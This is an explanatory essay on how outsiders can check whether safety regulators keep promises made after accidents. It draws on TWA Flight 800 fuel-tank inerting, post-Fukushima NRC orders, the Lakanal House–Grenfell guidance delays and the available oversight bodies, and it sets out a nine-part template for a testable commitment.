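# Checking over time whether safety regulators keep their promises after accidents

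## What regulators promise after an accident, and what there is to check

A safety regulator is a public body that sets and enforces safety rules for an industry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and aircraft makers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors. After a serious accident, the regulator usually makes a commitment, meaning a public promise of a stated change, and often adds an assurance that the same failure will not happen again. It can take ten or twenty years to find out whether the regulator kept its promise, and by then most of the people who heard it have stopped paying attention.

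The regulator shares the work with investigators and operators. An investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), finds the causes of the accident and recommends changes, usually without power to impose them. The operator, the company or agency that runs the hazardous system, has to buy the parts and retrain the crews. To check a promise, an outsider needs to know which of these bodies has done its share.

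### One fix, from the accident to the hangar

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. The explosion began in the nearly empty centre wing fuel tank. According to the FAA's retrospective, *Trans World Airways Flight 800, N93119*, air-conditioning units beneath the tank had run for about two and a half hours before the flight on a hot day. They warmed the vapour in the tank until a very small spark could ignite it.

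Five months later, nobody knew what the spark had been, but the board wrote to the FAA anyway. A recommendation is a request for a particular change, addressed to the body that can make it, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) is a good example. It asked the FAA to require changes that would stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures in their tanks at all. One option was inerting, which means feeding nitrogen into the tank so that there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. Military aircraft had used it for more than 25 years.

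A regulator may have to answer such a letter. The US pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, acknowledges in its *NTSB Safety Recommendations* that it has a legal duty to respond to the board. But a regulator can say no, and the FAA's first public answer came close to that. In *Fuel Tank Ignition Prevention Measures* (1997), the FAA asked for comments and said that it was "not currently considering or proposing any regulatory action". Its approach was to keep sparks out of tanks and accept that the vapour would be flammable for part of some flights. Earlier studies had found inerting too expensive, and the agency had proposed it in the 1970s and then withdrawn the proposal.

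So the FAA concentrated on eliminating ignition sources. In 2001 it made manufacturers re-examine their designs for anything that could ignite a tank, and over the years it issued more than 150 airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. The search kept turning up new ignition sources. In March 2001 the empty centre tank of a Thai Airways 737 exploded at a gate in Bangkok and killed a flight attendant. Even then, FlightGlobal reported, the FAA ruled out inerting on cost-benefit grounds. The agency changed its mind partly because of its own tests. Military systems held oxygen at 9% or less to survive enemy fire, but the tests showed that 12% gave enough protection against the hazards an airliner is likely to meet, which made a cheaper system possible. The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and issued it in July 2008, twelve years after the 1996 crash.

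The corrective action, the concrete change meant to remove the cause of the failure, was equipment that puts nitrogen in the tank. Airlines had to install it on each affected aircraft. The FAA's *Compliance Plans for Retrofit of Flammability Reduction Means*, a 2014 notice to operators, listed the deadlines: half of each airline's affected passenger fleet by 26 December 2014 and the rest by 26 December 2017, with an extra year for airlines that had begun using ground air conditioning by 2009. The agency advised each airline to give its FAA inspector a list of every aircraft that needed the equipment, with a schedule. According to the Newsday editorial *Flight 800 fixes still needed*, the FAA also proposed a $13.57 million penalty against Boeing, the manufacturer, for missing its 2010 deadline to supply the retrofit instructions.

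The retrofit also covered less than the board had requested. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB thought the FAA's proposal did not go far enough, since it covered only centre wing tanks and only passenger aircraft. The final rule still exempted all-cargo aircraft from the retrofit, so a regulator can fully keep a commitment like this one without carrying out the whole recommendation.

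The last step is for inspectors to confirm the change, and a nuclear example has clearer public dates for this step. During the Fukushima accident of March 2011, people at the plant feared that a pool of spent fuel had boiled dry. The NRC wrote that repeated attempts to refill the pools diverted resources and attention from other work. On 12 March 2012, after NRC (2012) staff had evaluated the accident themselves, the commission issued its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation*, which required every US plant to have a reliable gauge of the water level in its pools. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC finalizes guidance for post Fukushima requirements* gave the compliance deadline as 31 December 2016. The NRC's *Post Fukushima Order Implementation Status* (2021) reports that every operating reactor complied by 30 June 2017 and that inspectors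 had finished at every site by 28 June 2019.

### What "closed" means

Investigators keep a list of their recommendations and eventually close each one. Closure is the formal decision that a recommendation or commitment needs no further action, and it does not always mean the problem was fixed. Under the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the board labels a recommendation "Closed—Acceptable Action" when the recipient's response indicates that it has completed the action. It uses "Closed—Unacceptable Action" when the recipient disagrees and the board sees no point in arguing further. In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

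Even when a recommendation is closed as acceptable, the closure may be based only on documents. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, after a part of its tail control came unscrewed because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB closed three of the resulting recommendations in April 2026. By then the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent operators a message about unapproved seals. These were sensible steps, and the ones the board had asked for, but they don't guarantee that a mechanic will fit a new lock ring. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made field checks on five NTSB recommendations that tracking systems listed as closed, it found that four still had work outstanding, mostly at airports.

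The NTSB itself can claim an improvement before aircraft have been modified. Its *Explosive Mixtures in Fuel Tanks on Transport Category Aircraft* credits the improvement to the 2008 rule under the heading "We Are Safer", but does not give the number of modified aircraft.

### Promising to change others, and promising to change oneself

Most of the TWA story is about a promise to make operators change. The regulator is reasonably well placed to check that sort of promise, because it has inspectors and legal powers, and whether an aircraft carries the nitrogen equipment is a yes-or-no question.

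A regulator may also promise to change itself by writing a rule it should have written earlier, inspecting more sceptically or no longer accepting a manufacturer's assumptions. This is harder to check, mainly because the regulator, which would normally do the checking, is now the one that needs it. For instance, after workers found severe corrosion in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, the task force, the managers who reviewed its 51 recommendations and the offices that wrote the action plan all belonged to the NRC, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. This doesn't imply bad faith, but it means that an outsider depends on the agency's account of its own reform. AI developers are in a similar position when they promise to tighten safety rules that they wrote for themselves. Changes such as more sceptical inspection are also often less tangible than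 a new part, which can be identified by its serial number.

Some promises can still be checked. AVweb's *NTSB's Push For Safer Airline Fuel Tanks (Still)…* reported that the FAA had promised its new fuel-tank rule by late 2004 and missed the date. Anyone could check this promise about the agency's own conduct because it had a date and rules are published openly. It helped a good deal that a separate body, the NTSB, was tracking progress. In July 2005 its acting chairman complained that tanks were "as flammable today as they were in 1996" (Claims Journal, 2005). But no deadline could have shown whether the FAA had become any better at weighing a rare catastrophe against the cost of preventing it.

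### Four questions

With either sort of promise, an outsider can ask four things.

1. Was the change made?
2. Does it work?
3. Did the danger fall?
4. Did the change last?

A regulator can easily make a promised change that doesn't prevent further accidents or doesn't last. In an invented case, a fuel depot overfills a storage tank because its level gauge sticks, and the spill catches fire. The regulator promises that this will not happen again and orders all 40 depots in the country to fit a separate high-level alarm. Two years later, inspectors have seen 40 alarms, and the regulator announces that it has kept its word. It has made the change, but the alarm sounds only when the tank is almost full, and at normal pumping speed nobody can shut the valve in time. The number of overfills per thousand deliveries has not changed, partly because some depots now rely on the alarm instead of a night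 attendant. By the fifth year, crews tired of false alarms have disconnected eleven of the 40.

Most of these failures have occurred with real fuel tanks. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes a 2006 directive that required airlines to inspect and sleeve certain wires on the MD-80. In April 2008 the agency learned that some airlines had not done the work properly and had flown aircraft without the protection, so the change had been only partly made. In another case, the change was made but did not work. The wing tank of a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground in Bangalore in May 2006, after workers had fitted Teflon sleeving that was supposed to stop pump wires from arcing. According to the FAA's initial information, the modification made the sleeving wear out early and created an unsafe condition of its own.

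A fix can also stop working as parts age. Manufacturers' tests had found some fuel-gauge probes free of arcing at 2,000 volts. The FAA reports that after more than 30 years in service, some arced at as little as 50 volts. Nobody had noticed because the industry assumed that such parts would fail harmlessly and scheduled no inspections for them. An effectiveness review is meant to catch this kind of problem by checking, some time after a corrective action is completed, whether it removed the cause and is still working.

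A failed fix may lead to a recurrence, which is a new failure with the same cause as one that someone said they had fixed. The number of recurrences depends on how broadly one describes the cause. Nearly all later explosions will count if the cause of the TWA explosion was flammable vapour in a heated tank, but hardly any will if it was one particular short circuit. The NTSB took the broader view, and listed among the contributing factors the belief that designers could prevent explosions solely by excluding every ignition source.

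### Why the promises are so broad

Officials have to address the public within days of an accident, but investigators need years to find the cause. Suspicion of terrorism dominated the TWA inquiry for more than two years, and the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* never identified the source of ignition with certainty. In the first week, people want to know whether to board the next flight. Officials who don't yet know the cause can't promise a specific repair, so they can only promise an outcome.

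Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the FAA's early statements about fuel tanks were rather guarded and its broadest one came twelve years later. "Our intent today is to close the door on fuel-tank explosions", its acting head told a news conference in July 2008, according to AVweb's *FAA Mandates Fuel-Tank Changes For Airlines*. On the eve of the crash's anniversary, the transportation secretary said she wanted to do everything possible to spare examiners another shattered plane, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Mandates Center Fuel Tank Inerting Technology* (2008). In the rule itself, the FAA wrote only that the required steps "should greatly reduce the chances" of an explosion. The agency had the same facts for the rule as for the news conference, but it was addressing a different audience.

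Such assurances can be useful. People have to decide whether to fly, or to go on living near a reactor, before any repair exists, and a regulator that judges the remaining risk tolerable should say so. The NRC did this in 2012, when it declared operating plants safe to keep running while ordering them to install the new gauges. An early commitment can also be specific before the full cause is known. The NTSB's letter of December 1996 was about the vapour, which investigators already understood, and their later failure to identify the spark did not weaken it. Even a broad promise gives outsiders a statement they can quote back to the person who made it.

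Checking whether a regulator kept its promises cannot prove that an accident will never recur. The FAA did not claim that much in writing. It forecast that, without further measures, fuel tank explosions would destroy four more US-registered airliners in 35 years, and it expected the 2008 rule to prevent one or two accidents. It also conceded that it was unlikely ever to find and remove every source of ignition. With so few accidents expected, a decade without one is weak evidence that the changes worked. If explosions occurred at random at the forecast rate, the chance of a decade without one would be roughly one in three, even if nobody had changed anything.

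Confidence therefore has to come mostly from checking the equipment itself: how many aircraft have it installed, whether measurements show that it keeps oxygen low enough, and whether inspections find it still running years later. Each of these findings can raise or lower confidence that the danger has fallen. A single explosion after the retrofit would not show that the FAA had broken its written commitment, which allowed for that possibility, but it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the door was closed.

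## Writing the promise as a claim that can fail

An outsider can check a promise only if some result would show that the regulator had broken it. "Lessons have been learned" fails this test because it doesn't specify what the lesson was or who should have learned it, so nothing that happens later can count against it. An AI developer's promise to take safety more seriously would also fail.

The remedy is to add the missing parts. In the invented fuel depot example, the regulator might say after the fire only that lessons have been learned. The table shows that statement rewritten as a commitment with nine parts, using invented figures. This time the regulator chooses a valve that closes automatically instead of an alarm.

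| Part | What the regulator writes | What an outsider can now test |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The chief inspector will issue the order, and each depot's operator will do the work | Whom to question if nothing happens |
| What changes | A valve that stops the inflow automatically when a tank is 95% full | Whether the depots have the equipment that the regulator promised |
| Where it applies | Every tank at all 40 depots | Whether the regulator has left any tank out |
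| By when | 31 December next year | Whether the work is late |
| Baseline | 0.5 overfills per thousand deliveries in the three years before the fire | Whether a later figure is any better |
| Measure of success | 0.1 or fewer in the two years after installation | Whether overfills fell after the depots installed the valves |
| Evidence | A public list, every quarter, of tanks, installation dates, test results and overfills | Whether the regulator's account agrees with what crews report |
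| Result that counts as failure | Any tank without a valve after the deadline, or a rate of 0.25 or more | Whether the regulator has broken its word, without having to ask it |
| Effectiveness review | Surprise tests at ten depots in the fifth year | Whether the valves still work |

The baseline and the failure result are easy to leave out. Without a baseline, the regulator can present 0.3 overfills per thousand deliveries as good news whatever the rate was before. Naming the failure result in advance stops the regulator from changing what counts as failure once the figures arrive. In this example, a rate between 0.1 and 0.25 would be inconclusive, which is acceptable if the regulator says so beforehand.

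A British commitment of 2013 had a rough date and very little else.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. It spread on the outside of the building as well as the inside, and falling debris started fires on lower floors. The Department for Communities and Local Government was the regulator responsible for the building regulations and for Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety.

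The department showed little interest in reviewing its guidance. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), Brian Martin, the official mainly responsible for it, wrote eleven days after the fire that he saw no need to change it. In November 2009 testers burned some of the panels from under the bedroom windows. The panels performed so badly that the testers called off a further test for fear of damaging their equipment. Even then the department sought no more advice on whether its rules were strong enough.

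The coroner, Frances Kirkham, acted as the investigator. At the inquests in early 2013, a surveyor giving expert evidence said the guidance required the panels to resist fire for 30 minutes, then said 120 minutes, and the next day said it required no fire resistance at all. The jury found that the panels fell short of "Class 0", the guidance's standard for how far flame may spread across a surface. It added that even Class 0 panels would not have stopped the fire from reaching the flat where one of the victims died.

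In *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*, a letter dated 28 March 2013, Kirkham (2013) told the secretary of state, Eric Pickles, that the guidance was "a most difficult document to use". She recommended that the department review it to make sure it was clear about fire spreading over outside walls, made sense to people without specialist knowledge, and helped those who refurbish older housing. The law gave Pickles 56 days to reply with details of any action, but Kirkham set no date for finishing the review.

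Pickles replied on 20 May that he had commissioned research. Full Fact's *Fire safety regulations* quotes him as writing, "We expect this work to form the basis of a formal review", with a new edition in 2016/17. He did not say whether he accepted her recommendations on the guidance, and the people involved later disagreed about whether he had. Pickles told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he thought he had accepted the first one. Martin had told a junior minister in 2014 that the department had rejected it. Martin's deputy director believed that it "was not absolutely accepted or absolutely rejected".

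Kirkham's first recommendation was about outside walls. Officials advised a review of the whole document instead, and in September 2015 they proposed making that part of a four-year overhaul of the building regulations. The first step was to be a discussion paper, due by the end of June 2015. The date moved to early 2016 and then to May 2016. By October the official in charge thought the paper was ready, but the minister's office was busy with a housing white paper. The minister, Gavin Barwell, approved the discussion paper in April 2017, just as a general election began, and there is no record that anyone told the officials.

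On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. The department had still not published the discussion paper, or the seven research papers on fire safety it had held since February 2015. None of the seven dealt with outside walls. A separate study did, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry called it "fundamentally flawed in almost every respect".

Even after the fire, outsiders could not easily learn how far the work had got. Parallel Parliament's *Fire Safety* (2017) records a peer complaining on 27 June that a minister had described the revision as not yet started. Parallel Parliament's *High Rise Flats* (2017) records a written answer nine days later that the work "was being progressed". Both descriptions were defensible because there was no list of steps to check them against.

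The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the department's response to the Lakanal House fire had been inadequate and that officials had been complacent about learning from it. It also concluded that by 2017 the department had forgotten how urgent its commitment to the coroner was.

### How the missing parts let it slip

The commitment had a date, but Pickles gave it only as an expectation, and there were no earlier deadlines that would have revealed a delay. When officials briefed Barwell in 2016, "2016/17" had become "during this parliament", which he took to mean 2020.

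No particular person was responsible for keeping the promise. Four junior ministers held the post between the coroner's letter and the Grenfell fire. At least two of them apparently never saw the letter, and the department had no procedure for recording coroners' recommendations.

The missing baseline hid a disagreement about how much of the problem remained. Kirkham had examined the 2000 edition, which applied when builders refurbished Lakanal House. Martin and others thought the 2006 edition had already dealt with much of her concern, so they saw no hurry. Their argument may have had merit, but Pickles never put it to her. If he had been required to write down what was wrong with the current edition, the disagreement would have come out in 2013.

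There was also no measure of success. Pickles wanted guidance that was easier to understand, and the expert's three answers at the inquests had already suggested that the existing guidance was hard to follow. The department could have asked twenty builders and twenty building inspectors whether a certain panel may go on a tower more than 18 metres high, and counted the right answers before and after the revision.

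Better drafting wouldn't have removed every obstacle, because government policy at the time required departments to cut existing regulation whenever they added more, and officials felt unable to press for stricter rules. But if Pickles had named an official and published dates for each step, somebody would have had to announce that the department was late.

The government now does more of this. *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists milestones and an expected completion date for each of the Grenfell recommendations, with quarterly updates. The government had accepted 49 of the 58 in full and nine "in principle", according to a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, *The Government's Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower*. The government warns that the dates may move, which is tolerable if the old dates stay visible next to the new ones.

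### Would action have prevented Grenfell?

A witness told a House of Lords committee that the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the government had made the changes the inquest recommended, according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes being* (2024). The committee did not make this finding itself. Inside Housing's *The lost lessons of Lakanal* went further, stating in its headline that politicians had missed the chance to stop Grenfell.

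The dates count against the stronger version. Contractors finished refurbishing Grenfell Tower, including its combustible cladding, in mid-2016, and Pickles had promised the new edition for 2016/17. The department could have kept its promise and still published the guidance after the cladding was installed.

Only the quicker, narrower review that Kirkham asked for could have reached the designers in time. It would also have had to conclude that Class 0 was the wrong standard, and she had asked for clarity, not a ban. Class 0 concerns the surface, so a panel with a highly flammable plastic core can meet it. Many people in the industry believed that such a panel was acceptable at any height. A plain statement that it was not might have changed the choice of cladding, if the people choosing it had read the guidance and followed it.

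The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no single cause of the fire, and wrote that lessons from Lakanal House "might have improved the robustness and clarity of the regulatory regime" before the refurbishment. The evidence supports the claim that the department wasted a real chance to make the fire less likely, but not the claim that acting on those lessons would have prevented it.

### Judging a fix by its kind

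A commitment can have all nine parts and still commit the regulator to a weak action. An outsider can often tell from the kind of corrective action, before any results exist. Safety specialists generally rank removing a hazard or changing equipment as most effective, and retraining or reminding people as among the least effective. New procedures rank somewhere in between or, in some rankings, also near the bottom. They reason that a physical change keeps working when staff are tired or new to the job, whereas training has to succeed again with each person.

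New guidance for builders ranks low on this scale because it works only if they read it and comply. After Grenfell, the government banned panels with ordinary polyethylene cores from all outside walls and strictly limited combustible materials in the walls of buildings over 18 metres. These rules come much closer to removing the hazard, although inspectors still have to catch builders who ignore them. Hardware can also be weak, as in the depot example, where the alarm depended on somebody reaching a valve in time.

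The best counts of strong and weak actions come from hospitals, because researchers have rated many hospital investigations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Many of these investigations are root-cause analyses, which trace an incident to the conditions that allowed it. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of serious incidents in three Australian states, of which 39% used root-cause analysis. The investigators made 1,006 recommendations. Some contained more than one kind of action, so the researchers gave 1,314 ratings: 6% strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. Only a fifth of the investigations produced a strong recommendation.

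One strong action in the Australian sample was to change an electronic form so that only a sufficiently senior doctor could alter the criteria for an emergency call. A weak one was to make sure that the relevant department heard about the lessons, which is equivalent to saying that "lessons have been learned".

Other counts are similar. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on local health care investigations in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* and rated less than 7% of recommendations as strong or aimed at the wider system. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) rated 39 recommendations from England's national patient-safety investigators and found 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. The investigators also worded their recommendations vaguely, asking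 national bodies to "consider" or "assess" things and rarely specifying who should do the work.

These ratings estimate how likely an action is to work, but the researchers did not measure whether patients became safer. The line between medium and weak is also unclear, since the Australian team rated changes to existing policies as medium while the English team rated new policies as weak. The English recommendations went to national bodies, which mostly work through policy, so a low score was partly to be expected. Strong actions were scarce in all three studies, though, so that conclusion seems safe.

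An outsider should treat a weak rating as a reason to ask more questions, since some problems have no engineering solution. If a regulator's only response to an accident is retraining, the outsider can fairly ask what will make people behave differently in five years.

### The case against precision

A regulator might reply that this precision would make matters worse, because officials who must say in advance what would count as failure will promise less and then work to satisfy the wording of a promise instead of its purpose.

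Some evidence supports the first part. One of the English investigators told Peerally and colleagues that "we've had to soften" recommendations because the bodies that would have to carry them out called them unachievable. The same bargaining could happen over a target or a deadline.

Box-ticking is a danger mainly when the regulator measures only the action. If the depot regulator only counts valves, depots will install valves whether or not they reduce overfills. Measuring the overfill rate as well makes it harder to pass off installation alone as success. Depots could then stop reporting small spills, so somebody should compare their reports with the fuel records, although no set of measures can completely prevent cheating.

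The objection about ambition does not fit the Lakanal case well, because there the ambition caused much of the delay. The department's most senior official defended the wider review as more coherent and easier to track. But officials never offered ministers the option of revising the guidance on outside walls first, and the deputy director later agreed that they should have. A regulator can announce a large reform and still promise to finish one small, urgent piece of it by a fixed date.

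A measurable promise will still leave something out, because no number can capture a change such as more sceptical inspection. For such changes, the regulator can at least set a date for an outside review and say in advance which inspection files the reviewers can read.

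## Choosing who checks, and what powers they need

Even a commitment with all nine parts needs somebody to check it, and an honest checker may still lack the access or time to do it well. A committee that never visits a site has to rely on what officials write to it, and a foreign expert who stays for two weeks will have left before the work falls behind. The table compares the usual candidates and gives the common pattern for each, since details vary between countries.

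| Checker | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | Can it publish unasked? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator itself | Government appoints its heads; taxpayers or industry fees pay | All its own files, and sites through its inspectors | Yes, but it chooses what to release | Permanent |
| US inspector general | President or agency head appoints; Congress pays | The agency's records, by legal right | Yes | Permanent office, but the president can dismiss many of its holders |
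| National auditor | Usually appointed with the legislature's approval; public funds | Government records, by legal right; private companies less easily | Yes | Permanent, often with a long fixed term for its head |
| Parliamentary committee | Parliament | Ministers, officials and papers; seldom sites | Yes | Members change, usually at elections |
| Implementation monitor | Government | Whatever its founding law allows, often including sites | Often on dates set by law | A few years |
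| Foreign peers | The host government invites them; the host or an international body pays | What the host shows them, including some inspections | The host can usually object | About two weeks, and perhaps one return visit |
| Court-appointed monitor | A judge appoints or approves; the monitored body usually pays | Whatever the court order allows, often a great deal | Reports to the court, which can publish | Until the order ends |
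| Victims' groups and the press | Nobody appoints them; donors, readers or advertisers pay | Public records, leaks and witnesses | Yes | As long as money and interest last |

### The regulator and its auditors

The regulator's own account is useful because its staff hold the files and can inspect every site, while an outsider might manage only a few. But the staff are judging their employer. The British government is also judging itself over Grenfell Tower, with ministers reporting their own progress on inquiry recommendations on a set of web pages, UK Government's *Public Inquiries*. In May 2025 the House of Commons housing committee said that the government should not be left "marking its own homework", according to Inside Housing's *MPs call for independent oversight to ensure Grenfell Inquiry recommendations are implemented*. The committee wanted an independent monitor at work before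 the tenth anniversary of the fire, in June 2027.

An inspector general is a watchdog within a US agency who also reports to Congress. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general examined why the agency had let the reactor keep running past the date by which its own staff had wanted an inspection. In December 2002, the inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC's chairman disputed this, but an agency reviewing itself would be unlikely to publish such a finding. Inspectors general are vulnerable to dismissal, however, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once in January 2025.

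National auditors are more independent of the agencies they check. The GAO, for example, has done field checks on supposedly closed recommendations. In Northern Ireland, the audit office agreed to monitor the recommendations of an inquiry into a renewable heating subsidy whose costs had run out of control. In the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said this arrangement needed no new body. She added that it was easier than usual because 42 of the 44 recommendations were for the Northern Ireland Executive.

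An auditor may still need to hire engineers to judge whether a valve works. Britain's Parliament also lacks the resources to scrutinise regulators regularly, so another Lords committee has proposed an "Office for Regulatory Performance", modelled on the National Audit Office, according to Civil Service World's *Government should create NAO-like watchdog to scrutinise regulators, peers say*.

### The Lords committee of 2024

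The House of Lords appointed its Statutory Inquiries Committee in 2024 to examine how well public inquiries work. The committee's summary of its conclusions, *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024), points out that an inquiry ceases to exist as soon as it reports, so it cannot follow up with the government. Nobody systematically monitors whether ministers carry out the recommendations they accept.

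An earlier Lords committee made 33 recommendations on inquiries in 2014, and the government accepted 19. Lord Norton of Louth, who chaired the 2024 committee, told the Lords that as far as he could tell ministers had implemented none of the 19, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025).

Even this count is open to some argument, because nobody kept a list over the decade that would have settled it. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* (2025), an article by the barrister Rob Harland, credits the government with implementing one of the full 33 recommendations, a central Inquiries Unit that one of the committee's expert witnesses had not heard of. The government claims to have implemented two others, on keeping the contact details of former inquiry staff and sharing procedures.

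The committee considered letting inquiry chairs follow up their own recommendations. But many chairs are serving judges, and a judge who keeps scrutinising ministers may compromise their independence in other cases. It is also unclear in practice whether the law allows chairs to do this. The chair of the Manchester Arena bombing inquiry held public sessions on progress, while the Grenfell chair told the charity INQUEST that he had no power to do so. While it remains open, the Covid inquiry writes to any institution that fails to publish a plan, registers its "disappointment" after nine months, and asks for reasons after twelve.

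Instead, the committee proposed a permanent Public Inquiries Committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, to publish a tracker, question ministers and look for failures that several inquiries had found. The committee turned down Australian-style implementation monitors, although one member conceded in the same Lords debate that the model "works well". The objection, also recorded in Parallel Parliament, was that each monitor covers only one inquiry. Britain had 26 inquiries running or announced in January 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*. Norton added that it was constitutionally sounder for Parliament, rather than an independent body, to hold ministers to account.

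The point about numbers is a good reason not to appoint 26 monitors, but it doesn't rule out one permanent office with inspectors. INQUEST had proposed a similar body, a "national oversight mechanism" that would collect, analyse and follow up recommendations. Norton's constitutional argument is about who should question ministers and leaves open who should gather the facts. The proposed committee would gather them through research, letters to departments and evidence sessions, so it would depend heavily on what officials chose to tell it.

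Parliament has also rarely followed up on inquiries. Select committees had done so for only six of 68 since 1990, according to figures given in the debate. The Commons health committee did examine progress in depth after the inquiry into deaths at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, so a committee with the time and knowledge can do it. But a committee can't make a government answer. In Australia, the independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Government is ignoring parliament's best work* (2026) that ministers had left more than 50 committee reports since 2022 unanswered, with half of the replies more than a year overdue.

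The government replied in February 2025. It accepted many of the suggestions for running inquiries, but its answer on the new committee was "This recommendation is for Parliament" (UK Government, *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, 2025). Norton said the government had agreed with all the principal recommendations (UK Parliament, *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, 2025). That overstated the agreement, because the government had left the decision on the main recommendation, the new committee, to Parliament.

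By March 2026 the government had launched its public tracker but was still promising a handbook for inquiry staff "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026). The government last updated the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) on 27 November 2026, so the tracker is at least in use. An existing body, the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, now scrutinises inquiries and their recommendations, but neither its work nor the tracker includes site inspections. The committee's chair described Parliament's past efforts as "more miss than hit" and expected the overview work to fall to his committee, according to UK Parliament.

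### An Australian monitor at work

After bushfires killed 173 people in the state of Victoria in February 2009, a royal commission investigated and called for changes to fire safety and an independent monitor. The premier appointed Neil Comrie, a former head of the state police. According to the Bushfires Royal Commission Implementation Monitor's *Final Report* (2012), a 2011 Act then required him to assess whether agencies were making progress, whether their methods were effective, and whether each action worked. The second and third duties gave him grounds to check more than the agencies' paperwork.

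The government supported all 67 of the commission's final recommendations and split them into almost 300 actions. Comrie told the Lords committee that splitting them matters because one recommendation can contain three or four tasks, and an agency may complete the easy ones and overlook the rest. He wanted a named official and a deadline for each task. The agency proposed the deadline, and he held it to that date. He reported to Parliament every July from 2011 to 2014, with a team of only four people, one of them an office manager.

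Comrie's rule was "Don't tell me. Show me". One agency reported that its incident control centres, from which commanders would direct the response to a fire, were equipped and ready. Comrie sent staff to one, and they found that the equipment was there but nobody had installed it. He told the committee overseeing the agency, and he says the people responsible changed their attitude dramatically once they knew that somebody might come to check. This is his own account, given years later, but his 2012 report supports part of it, which says his first review, in March 2010, had already listed the readiness of some control centres as a major concern.

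Comrie was less independent than the title suggests. The premier chose him, and he had written that first review for the state. He also warned agencies privately when they were falling behind, so they could catch up before he criticised them in public. This probably got work done sooner, but readers of his reports could not see every problem he had found.

His reports could still be awkward for the government. In 2012 he recorded that about 60 actions were unfinished or not yet due. The state had commissioned a study of how residents had defended their homes, but it arrived too late to inform the safety policy it was meant for. He also admitted that two mild summers had given him little chance to see whether many of the changes would work in a serious fire.

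Parliament extended the monitor's post by two years because so much remained to be done. A later annual report listed 250 of the 300 actions as complete, according to Insurance News' *Bushfire complacency 'must be tackled'*. In his last report, the Bushfires Royal Commission Implementation Monitor (2014) proposed how the remaining actions should be tracked. Victoria's Inspector-General for Emergency Management (IGEM) then published progress reports in 2015 and 2016, according to IGEM's *Inspector-General for Emergency Management (2014 - 2018)*. A temporary monitor needs a successor like this to check the actions that are still unfinished when the monitor's term ends.

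### Foreign peers and judges

Few people understand a nuclear regulator's work as well as other nuclear regulators do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises peer reviews through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, but only when a government invites one. The government's regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of senior foreign regulators then spends about two weeks reading documents, interviewing staff and accompanying inspectors. The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of a standard, and suggestions where it could do better. The government may invite a team back a few years later to see what has changed.

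The follow-up team can mark a finding as open, closed, or "closed on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion". The third label means that the regulator hasn't finished the work but the reviewers expect it to. A high share of closed findings may therefore include a lot of unfinished work, and an outsider should count these findings separately.

Japan's experience shows a weakness of review by invitation. An IAEA team reviewed the country's nuclear regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent of the government's energy agency, although both belonged to the same ministry. The team also asked for a clearer division of work between the regulator and a separate safety commission. No follow-up review had taken place by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan then replaced the regulator with a new one outside the ministry. The reviewers had the expertise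 to see the problem, but nobody could require Japan to invite them back.

A court-appointed monitor has a judge's authority behind it. These monitors usually watch companies or public services such as police forces, so they are more relevant to an operator's promises than to a regulator's. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, a jury convicted the utility PG&E of federal crimes. The company began five years of probation in January 2017, and the conditions included an independent monitor. The monitor's inspectors later found that the company's contractors had missed hazardous trees near power lines, and the judge questioned PG&E about such failures in open court.

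Even so, PG&E's equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter while on probation. When the probation ended in January 2022, the judge called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". With access and a judge who took its findings seriously, the monitor could expose poor work, but it could not make an old electricity network safe in five years.

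### Victims and the press

Bereaved families often keep checking after everyone else has stopped. Deborah Coles, INQUEST's director, told the Lords committee that families often chase public bodies for updates because there is nowhere to look them up. Families have no right to enter a building or see a file. Coles said they too often learn of a broken promise only when somebody else dies.

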